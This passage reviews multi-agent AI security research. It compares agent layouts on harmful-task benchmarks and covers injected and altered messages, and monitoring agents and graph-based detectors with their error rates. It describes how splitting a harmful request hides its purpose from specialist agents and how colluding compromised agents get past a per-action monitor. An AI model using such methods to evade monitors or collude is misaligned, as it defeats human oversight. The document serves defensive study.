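To study collusion or a rigged vote, researchers have to keep the group of agents and change the relation between them, for example by cutting one channel or counting the votes differently.

Few evaluations compare a group of agents with a single agent or vary the relation between agents. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied a failure that a single agent could also have, and so needed a single-agent comparison, but only six made one. The other 15 show that their attacks work on groups, but not whether the group made the failure worse. An overlapping set of 36 works studied failures with no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of those varied the relevant relation between agents.

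Even a proper comparison can leave it partly unclear how much danger comes from the interaction. In AgentLeak, one of the six, final outputs leaked less with two agents than with one, but the messages between agents leaked most, and a single-agent system has no such messages to compare them with. Jamshidi's amplification factor measures what further discussion adds to false claims, but not how a single agent would have done.

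Detailed logs also don't establish how much danger comes from the agents' interaction. Twenty of the 44 works used a full record of each run. Such a record may show that the research agent read a page and the planner later booked a suite, without showing that one led to the other. Yang and colleagues found that only one of the 20 explicitly mapped which events depended on which. Even a map of dependencies doesn't prove a cause, so they recommend replaying the run with the suspected link removed.

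### Chains, stars and meshes

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, the other agents exchange messages only with a central agent, usually an orchestrator. In a mesh, every agent can message every other.

It is hard to predict whether a chain, a star or a mesh of agents is safest. In a chain, an attack has to survive every transfer, but each later agent receives only what the previous one passed on. In a star, the orchestrator can check everything, but its mistakes reach every sub-agent, and a sub-agent with a narrow task may not have information about the task's purpose. In a mesh, agents can check one another's statements, but a compromised agent can also reach all the others directly.

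Shared memory is a separate design choice that determines which earlier messages and actions an agent can read. A shared log may help an agent notice that several innocent-looking steps add up to something harmful. But it can also preserve an injection or false claim, so removing a compromised agent isn't enough to repair the system.

### Harmful requests

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared the three layouts on three existing benchmarks. In all three benchmarks, the attacker is the user, who openly asks for something harmful. BrowserART has tasks for a web browser, RedCode-Gen has requests for malicious software, and OS-Harm has tasks on a desktop computer. In the group layouts, the researchers divided the tools among four specialist agents.

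The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed:

| Benchmark | Harmful tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 100 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| RedCode-Gen | 160 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| OS-Harm | 44 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The star was the riskiest layout on BrowserART and the safest group layout on the other two benchmarks, but the evidence only partly supports this reversal. On RedCode-Gen, the star completed 28 harmful tasks and the chain 68, a much larger difference than chance would explain. The mesh completed 33, close to the star's total. The OS-Harm percentages represent two, four, seven and six tasks, too few to rank the layouts.

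Hagag and colleagues attribute the results to how much of the request each agent could see. In the browser star, the orchestrator broke a harmful request into single clicks and page visits, so the specialists could see little of its purpose. All the agents in the mesh knew the full goal, and they refused more often. They also completed fewer harmless tasks, 81.0% compared with 97.6% in the star. In the RedCode-Gen chain, agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the software in turn, so a harmful request could look like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

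Dividing the tools seems to matter more than having an orchestrator. On BrowserART, an orchestrator with one agent to carry out its plan completed 5% of the harmful tasks, no more than the single agent did. An orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%.

Shared memory had no consistent effect on safety. Hagag and colleagues tested it with a star and a mesh on each benchmark, and they count one case where safety improved, two where it got worse and three with no clear effect. On RedCode-Gen, for example, harmful completions rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

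The model also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any layout. Llama 70B, a weaker open model, completed 35% in a star and 36% in a mesh, so the mesh isn't reliably safe even on the benchmark where it did best with GPT-4o.

The same group later repeated the browser test with more models. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, report these percentages of harmful tasks completed:

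| Model | Single agent | Star | Mesh | Star with shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17 | 36 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

For Qwen3-235B, the star layout added 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 31), while the difference between the mesh layout and the single agent could be due to chance. The other two models refused nearly all the requests in every layout. Interaction therefore roughly doubled the danger from the model that already complied fairly often, and had little measurable effect on the two that rarely did.

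ORBIT also tests collusion, which only a group can commit. Agents running on GPT-5.4 fixed faults in shared software while one compromised agent, or a colluding pair, tried to insert a security flaw. A monitor that judged each action separately reduced the lone compromised agent's success from 72% to 12% of 50 runs. The colluding pair succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor. Hagag and colleagues think this is because each colluding agent's actions can look harmless individually.

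### Altered messages

The mesh did best again in a test with a different attack. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) replaced the messages on one channel at a time with relevant but false ones. In their customer-service system, five agents decide on refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each sees only the records its role requires. The average attack success rate ranged from about 35% in a chain to 10% in a mesh.

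In a mesh, an agent that receives a false record may get the correct one from another agent, but in a chain it has no other source. The type of work matters for the same reason. When identical agents debated a question they had all received, the average rate was at most about 7% in any layout.

The averages make the mesh look safer than it may be, because they are rates per channel. A chain of five agents has 4 one-way channels, so at 35% an attacker could spoil a typical task through 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 of them. A mesh of five has 20, so at 10% the attacker could spoil a typical task through 2. The mesh is clearly better against an attacker who controls a random channel, but the averages don't show an advantage against one who can choose the channel.

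The most vulnerable fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks in the customer-service test. Li and colleagues' method, MESA, is meant to find these channels in advance. It combines the shape of the network with a version of the removal test that cuts each channel, or replaces its messages with empty filler, and measures how much accuracy the group loses on ordinary tasks. The top tenth of channels in its ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random tenth. An operator who can't monitor every channel could start with those ranked highest. The customer-service test had only 20 tasks and used small open models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

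More connections between agents can help or hurt, depending on what the attacker controls. Jamshidi's attacker controlled an agent, which has a larger audience in a denser network, and false claims grew more when all the agents read one another than when they formed a ring. Li and colleagues' attacker controlled one channel, and a denser network gives that channel's receiver more honest messages to compare.

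### Which results apply to injection, false claims and leakage

The browser, desktop and malicious-software tests don't directly concern any of the three attack families, because in them the user asks for the harm. Hagag and colleagues explicitly exclude indirect injection and hostile agents from *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. ORBIT supports injection attacks, but its reported experiments cover harmful requests, compromised agents and collusion. Li and colleagues' work on altered messages comes closest to these attacks, because the messages carry false claims that other agents may adopt. But the attacker must control a channel to alter messages, while a planted claim usually comes from a web page or a participating agent.

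The ranking of layouts could easily reverse for the three families. A mesh helped against harmful requests because every agent could see the whole goal. The same visibility could let an injected instruction reach more agents, and in Lee and Tiwari's experiments, self-copying injection did better when agents could read the full message history. The conflict is sharpest for private data, because a specialist that sees only its own step may not notice that it is helping with a fraud, but it also can't leak a passport number it never received.

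### Why attack success rates can't be ranked

Some of the results in this field look almost identical:

| Result | What the attacker did | What counted as success | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31%, GPT-4o in a star (Hagag and colleagues) | Asked for a harmful browser task | The agents completed the task | All harmful tasks |
| 35%, average for a chain (Li and colleagues) | Altered the messages on one channel | A correct decision became wrong | Tasks the agents got right without an attack |
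| 36.1%, GPT-4.1 on MultiAgentDojo | Planted an instruction in tool results | The agents carried out the attacker's goal | All pairs of a user task and an attack goal |

These figures don't show that the three systems are about equally safe. A user's harmful request, a false refund record and an instruction in an email are different events, and a system could resist one but fail against another. The cases counted also differ. If a group gets only half its tasks right without an attack, and an attack spoils 35% of those, the reported rate is 35% but the attack has changed 17.5% of all tasks. Even within one study, two layouts may get different tasks right without an attack, so their rates would cover different tasks.

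Thirteen of the 44 works in Yang and colleagues' audit calculated an attack success rate, but with different units and definitions of success. The review recommends giving these rates more specific names, such as a rate per agent, per message or per run. It also recommends measuring each stage of an attack that spreads, since a single final rate doesn't show whether the first agent ignored an injection or a filter stopped it after it had passed through four agents.

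The definition of a successful attack can change the result of a single experiment. ORBIT's formula counts an attack as successful if any agent carries out a harmful action, but the 36% for Qwen3-235B in a star includes only runs in which the agents completed the harmful task. In another 41% of runs, they took harmful actions without completing the task, so the rate under the formula would be 77%.

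The choice of measure can also change which system looks safer. On OS-Harm, GPT-4o working alone completed fewer harmful tasks than the star, 4.5% against 9.1%. But GPT-4o alone took at least one harmful action in 22.7% of tasks, compared with 15.9% for the star. These are again small numbers of tasks.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" or on measurements that don't capture the intended property. Its examples are mainly of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also cites statistical work warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Scoring adds further error. ORBIT's automated judge agreed with a human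 grader on 91% of a sample of 100 runs, so a difference of a few points between two layouts could come partly from the judge.

Comparisons are much more reliable within one study that changes only the layout, not the model, tasks, attack or scoring. Both papers by Hagag and colleagues contain such a comparison on BrowserART, where a star layout raised GPT-4o's rate from 10% to 31% and Qwen3-235B's from 17% to 36%. Together, the increases are evidence that a star can make harmful browser requests more likely to succeed. They don't show that Qwen3-235B in a star is more dangerous than GPT-4o in one, because the two papers used different software and divided the work differently.

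## Agents that monitor the conversation

In many layouts, no single agent reads enough of the conversation to notice that something is wrong. Developers can add an agent that reads the others' messages and raises alerts. Gosmar and Dahl call this a Sentinel Agent.

### Sentinels and the Coordinator

In Gosmar and Dahl's design, Sentinels scan messages for attacks. A Coordinator Agent writes the security rules, distributes them to the Sentinels, collects their alerts and decides how to respond. It can tighten the rules, warn the other agents, or quarantine an agent by cutting off its access to the conversation. It can also have several Sentinels check a doubtful claim.

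Gosmar and Dahl object to building the same checks into every agent instead, because every developer would then have to write and maintain them, with inconsistent results. In the travel system, the traveller would have to trust the vendor's company to check its own agent honestly. A single agent also can't easily detect a pattern that involves several others, such as two agents that always confirm each other's claims.

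A Sentinel creates a privacy risk because it has to read messages to inspect them. If the planner posts a passport number, the Sentinel receives a copy and its audit log may keep another. Yang and colleagues note that broad oversight can concentrate sensitive information in one place. Gosmar and Dahl recommend removing personal details before they spread and anonymising or encrypting logs.

### What a monitor can block

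Whether a Sentinel can stop a message or only report it depends on where it sits:

| Placement | What it reads | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside one agent (a "sidecar") | That agent's messages | Block or change a message before the agent sends or reads it | Every protected agent needs its own Sentinel |
| As a gateway | Every message that passes through it | Block, change or redirect a message | It can delay every message, and its failure can stop the conversation |
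| As a listener | Every message in the shared channel | Raise an alert | Other agents may act before the alert arrives |

A sidecar suits rules that concern one agent. For example, a Sentinel beside the planner could remove the passport number from any message to the channel. A gateway applies the same rules to agents from different companies without changing their software. A listener is the easiest to add because the other agents work as before, but the Coordinator has to act on its alerts.

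Gosmar and Dahl's travel system used a listener. In one case in its published log, the vendor agent posted an injected instruction to book a particular flight. The listener raised an alert about 10.6 seconds later, and the Coordinator quarantined the vendor agent after about 14 seconds. In the meantime, the vendor agent posted two more messages, one with contact details for payment. A planner with a booking tool could have bought the ticket before the quarantine began.

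An earlier design passed each answer through the checking agents. Gosmar, Dahl and Gosmar (2025), in *Prompt Injection Detection and Mitigation via AI Multi-Agent NLP Frameworks*, used four agents in sequence. The first answers the user's prompt, a sanitiser removes signs of injection from the answer, a policy enforcer checks the cleaned version, and an evaluator scores the result. The sanitiser also sends the policy enforcer notes on what it found.

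Gosmar and colleagues tested this filter on 500 injection prompts, 50 in each of ten categories, and report a marked reduction in successful injections. Because every prompt was an injection, the test couldn't measure how often the filter spoils a harmless answer. The filter also runs only after the first agent has responded, which is early enough for a chatbot that only writes text, but an agent with tools might already have acted on the injection.

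### How a Sentinel detects attacks

Gosmar and Dahl's design combines four methods:

- Fixed rules search each message for certain text patterns. The travel system's listener has four, which cover attempts to override instructions or safeguards and requests for passwords or sensitive files. They take almost no time, but they can't distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes one.
- Behavioural checks compare a message with the same sender's earlier ones. They flag a burst of more than eight messages in ten seconds, repeated wording, or a message much longer than usual.
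- Inspection by a language model takes the meaning into account. The model reads the message with its conversation and gives a risk score from 0 to 1 for each type of attack. The Sentinel flags the message if the score for injection is at least 0.7 or any other score is at least 0.5.
- Fact-checking compares a claim with outside sources. Neither of Gosmar and Dahl's tests used it.

### The 2025 and 2026 tests

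The September 2025 test reported a 100% detection rate, but all 162 messages were attacks, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Gosmar and Dahl also didn't test the detectors separately, so the result doesn't show which of them detected the attacks.

The attacks were probably easy as well. In 2025, fixed rules handled the exfiltration cases and caught all 49. In the November 2026 test, the rules caught none of the attacks rated medium or hard, so they caught at most 40 of the 100 exfiltration attempts.

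The 2026 test is much more informative because half of its 1,000 messages are harmless, and Gosmar and Dahl made many of these hard to classify. They include authorised data exports, discussions of security flaws and ordinary itinerary changes that contain suspicious phrases. The main inspector was Gemma 4 12B, a small open model that ran on a laptop.

Gemma 4 alone flagged 419 of the 500 attacks, a recall of 0.838. It also flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 0.114. Detection varied by type of attack:

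| Type of attack | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Tool abuse | 47 of 50 | 94% |
| Identity attacks | 44 of 50 | 88% |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Hallucination | 68 of 100 | 68% |

The low figure for hallucination isn't surprising, because the model could judge claims only from its own knowledge. The perfect score for exfiltration is impressive, but with 100 cases, the true detection rate could be about 97%.

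The overall figure also depends on the mix of easy, medium and hard attacks. Gemma 4 caught all 180 easy attacks, 79% of the medium ones and 69% of the hard ones. In a channel with mostly hard attacks, its recall would be closer to 69% than 84%.

Gemma 4 was worse at classifying attacks than at detecting them. It flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks but put only 8 of the 50 in the right category, labelling most of the others as prompt injection. This matters if the Coordinator chooses its response by category, since it might need to revoke a stolen credential to stop an impostor but might quarantine the agent that passed on an injection.

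### Combining detectors and adjusting thresholds

Adding the fixed rules to Gemma 4 made the Sentinel worse. When either Gemma 4 or the rules could flag a message, the Sentinel caught the same 419 attacks as Gemma 4 alone but flagged 84 harmless messages instead of 57.

The rules and behavioural checks were more useful with a second model, Qwen3 8B. Alone, Qwen3 8B caught 217 attacks and flagged 11 harmless messages. With the other detectors, it caught 276 attacks and flagged 58 harmless messages. Combining detectors can therefore help a model that flags few messages, while adding only false alarms to one that flags more.

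Requiring both the rules and Gemma 4 to flag a message cut false alarms to 23, but the Sentinel then caught only 130 attacks. The most useful combination let the two most precise rules flag messages by themselves and left everything else to Gemma 4. This gave the same results as Gemma 4 alone, and the Sentinel could skip the model for 89 of the 1,000 messages.

Much of the difference between the two models came from how they used the risk scale. Qwen3 often gave attacks a raised score that was still below the threshold. Gosmar and Dahl chose new thresholds on one half of the messages and tested them on the other half:

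| Model | Recall, original thresholds | Recall, adjusted | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 85.0% | 89.5% | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.7% | 68.9% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

With the adjustment, Qwen3 caught 78 more of the 267 attacks and raised only six more false alarms on the 244 harmless messages. Gemma 4 caught 12 more attacks and raised ten more false alarms. An operator who changes the Sentinel's model should therefore set the thresholds again, using examples from their own channel. When two models are compared at the same thresholds, a difference in scoring can look like a difference in ability.

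The main test could hardly assess the behavioural checks because almost every conversation had only one message. Gosmar and Dahl therefore wrote another 100 conversations of 7 to 12 messages, half of them attacks. The behavioural checks caught 40 of the 50 attacks but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations, including every one in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question and no others. In the travel system, the planner might ask the vendor agent several times whether a room is confirmed, and the checks would treat the repeated questions as probing.

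The fixed rules caught 23 of these 50 attacks without a false alarm. The two methods together caught all 50, but the 25 false alarms remained. Gosmar and Dahl suggest giving the behavioural result to the language model or the Coordinator as one piece of evidence instead of treating it as a verdict. They haven't tested whether the model would then recognise the repeated questions as harmless.

### When attacks are rare

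Suppose a channel carries 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. At Gemma 4's rates in the main test, the Sentinel would catch about 84 attacks (0.838 × 100) and also flag about 11,400 harmless messages (0.114 × 99,900). Only one alert in 137 would point to a real attack. If a person took a minute to check each alert, checking them all would take about 191 hours.

Adding the fixed rules would create another 5,400 false alarms and catch no more attacks. Qwen3 with adjusted thresholds would catch about 69 attacks and raise about 4,100 false alarms, so about one alert in 60 would be a real attack. An operator with few people to review alerts might prefer this setup, even though it would miss 15 more attacks.

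These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary channel, because the test deliberately used difficult harmless messages. But even if ordinary messages caused a tenth as many false alarms, Gemma 4 would raise more than 13 for each attack it caught.

For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. A test with 500 harmless messages can't confirm such a low rate, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. The test would need about 3,600 harmless messages with no false alarms.

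False alarms also make automatic quarantine risky. If each harmless message has an independent 11.4% chance of being flagged, an honest agent that posts ten messages has a 70% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.886<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.70). A Coordinator that quarantined agents after a single flag would soon stop the travel system from working. The Coordinator could instead hold back only the flagged message, ask another Sentinel to check it, or consult a person.

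Speed is the other practical problem. On the laptop, Gemma 4 took an average of 9.5 seconds per message and Qwen3 took 5.6 seconds. At Gemma 4's speed, 100,000 messages would take about 11 days, and a gateway that held every message for inspection would add more than two minutes to a 15-message conversation. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that on this hardware the model can work as a listener but can't block messages in a live conversation. Faster hardware would help, though the test doesn't show by how much.

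### How far the 2026 results carry over

Gosmar and Dahl warn that the test messages, which a language model wrote, may be easier for another language model to classify than attacks written by people. They used different model families for writing and detecting, which keeps a detector from recognising its own style but doesn't remove this problem.

The results for the fixed rules depend partly on how the researchers built the test. They rated attacks as easier when the wording matched what the rules look for, and they deliberately put the same phrases in some harmless messages. The rules might therefore catch more attacks and raise fewer false alarms on real traffic.

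Both detecting models were small, and the researchers tested them with one prompt on one machine. Much larger models are now available and would probably recognise more of the hard attacks, but the test can't show how many. The test also didn't include collusion or attacks that involve several agents, although Gosmar and Dahl's main argument for a dedicated monitor is that it can detect these.

### Detectors that compare agents

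Some detectors look for a compromised agent instead of judging each message by itself. They compare what the agents write and use the system's topology to work out which agents could have influenced which others.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, designed one that runs after each round of discussion:

1. A small language model turns each message into a list of numbers called an embedding. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
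2. The detector represents the conversation as a graph. Each agent has an embedding of what it has written, and each arrow has an embedding of the messages sent along it.
3. A graph neural network, a model designed for data of this kind, updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send messages to it. It then estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
4. Software cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so the others stop receiving their messages.

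The network learns from conversations in which the researchers labelled the attackers. Wang and colleagues tested it mostly on groups answering multiple-choice and mathematics questions. They call their first type of attack prompt injection, but the attackers are agents instructed to spread wrong answers, so these attacks are closer to planted claims. They define the attack success rate as the share of agents that answer wrongly or behave maliciously.

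In a star-shaped network of agents running on DeepSeek-V3, this share was 24.7% before discussion on a set of common-sense questions. After three rounds, it was 74.4% without G-Safeguard and 29.1% with it. The detector prevented most of the spread but didn't correct the initial wrong answers. After training on groups of eight, it also worked in a group of 65, where it reduced the share from 50.8% to 11.5%.

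The results were less consistent when attackers used tool outputs. With agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack success rate was higher with G-Safeguard in all four topologies, rising from 16.7% to 25.0% in the star, for example. The detector was trained on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents, and that training evidently doesn't always carry over to other models.

A detector that learns from labelled attacks may also miss new kinds of attack. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its detector only on normal conversations. The detector describes each agent by three embeddings: its own message, the average of its neighbours' messages, and the average of everyone's. The researchers create artificial attackers by adding random noise to some of the agents' embeddings. The detector learns to give normal agents similar descriptions and the altered agents different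 ones.

When the system is running, the detector gives each agent *i* an anomaly score:

*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> sim(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of agents, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the learned description of agent *i*, and sim measures how similar two descriptions are, up to 1 for identical ones. The agent least like the others gets the highest score.

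Suppose the planner and the vendor agent write that a museum opens on Mondays, and the research agent writes that it doesn't. If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the research agent, the planner and the vendor agent each score −(1 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = −0.70. The research agent scores −(1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 ≈ −0.47, the highest of the three. The detector would flag it whether it was lying or was the only agent that had checked the museum's website.

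Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors on GPT-4o mini agents. These are the attack success rates in a star after three rounds:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that spread wrong answers to common-sense questions | 50.3% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Malicious tool outputs | 43.6% | 6.9% | 12.6% |
| False entries in an agent's memory | 26.0% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

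G-Safeguard detected attackers better than BlindGuard when it had trained on labelled attacks of the same kind, but worse when the attack was new to it. On new attacks, across four topologies, G-Safeguard scored a random compromised agent above a random honest one 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Both figures come from an artificial test in which exactly three agents were compromised and the detector always flagged the three with the highest scores. In a conversation with no attackers, the same rule would cut off three honest agents. A real operator doesn't know the number of attackers and would need a score threshold, which would produce false alarms that this test doesn't measure.

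Some of the protection comes from cutting links, no matter which agents the detector flags. Miao and colleagues compared BlindGuard with TAM, a general-purpose anomaly detector. In a chain with false memories, TAM identified attackers about as well as guessing (51%), yet the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 13.3%. BlindGuard reduced it to 7.0%. In a randomly connected network, where messages have other routes, TAM didn't help, but BlindGuard still reduced the rate from 24.0% to 8.7%. The result from the randomly connected network is therefore better evidence that detection itself works.

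*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) adds time to the graph by giving each agent a separate point in each round. Its model learns to reconstruct the messages and links from a compressed version, and removes the agent whose part it reconstructs worst. The method covers accidental hallucinations as well as attacks, and detected more than 80% of anomalies on average.

GUARDIAN's advantage depends heavily on which system it is compared with. Groups with one compromised GPT-4o agent answered 72.1% of mathematics problems correctly with GUARDIAN, compared with 45.2% in an ordinary debate. But DyLAN, an existing framework without a dedicated defence, reached 70.3%. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 questions per subject, though they repeated each test three times.

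*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each protected agent a small model that scores the other agents' replies, instead of relying on a central monitor. In every round, the agent permanently blocks the *k* senders with the lowest scores. Other agents can still receive their messages, so one agent's mistake doesn't silence a sender completely. But each protected agent always blocks at least *k* others, even if the whole group is honest.

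Feng and Pan's abstract reports close to 100% detection within two rounds, but their comparison with other defences reports an accuracy of 85.9% to 92.1%, with 8% to 13% of honest agents wrongly flagged. The lower accuracy figures are the better guide because they come with a false-positive rate. The tests used groups of eight with three hostile agents, and detection made each conversation only about 5% longer.

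### Why quarantine doesn't repair the damage

By the time a detector finds a compromised agent, other agents may already have used what it wrote. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard limits further spread but can't prevent the first agents from being compromised. Honest agents may also keep believing a false claim after its source has stopped sending messages, as they did in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

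Yang and colleagues write that "containment is not recovery". After a compromised agent is contained, harmful material may survive in memories, saved files, credentials, delegated permissions and any new agents that it started. They found in their review that researchers had evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

Suppose the Coordinator quarantines the vendor agent for giving a false hotel location. The planner's itinerary still includes the hotel, the research agent has saved restaurants near the false address, and a train ticket may already be paid for. Either agent will use the false location again the next time it reads its notes.

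To recover, the system has to find everything that depended on the vendor's message, revoke any access the vendor agent passed on, correct the stored material, and check the result. Finding everything requires provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. If the planner's notes contain only "hotel near Times Square", no software can trace this to the vendor agent. The Coordinator could delete everything written since the vendor agent joined, but this would also discard the research agent's sound work.

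Some effects can't be undone, such as a non-refundable booking or a passport number that has reached a stranger. Only a check before the action can prevent these. SAIGuard, a defence described by Yang and colleagues, predicts how a message would change the system and can intercept it before delivery. A slower Sentinel could also be useful if the system delivered ordinary messages at once and held only bookings, payments and outgoing private data until the inspection finished. A traveller would hardly notice a 9.5-second wait before a hotel booking.
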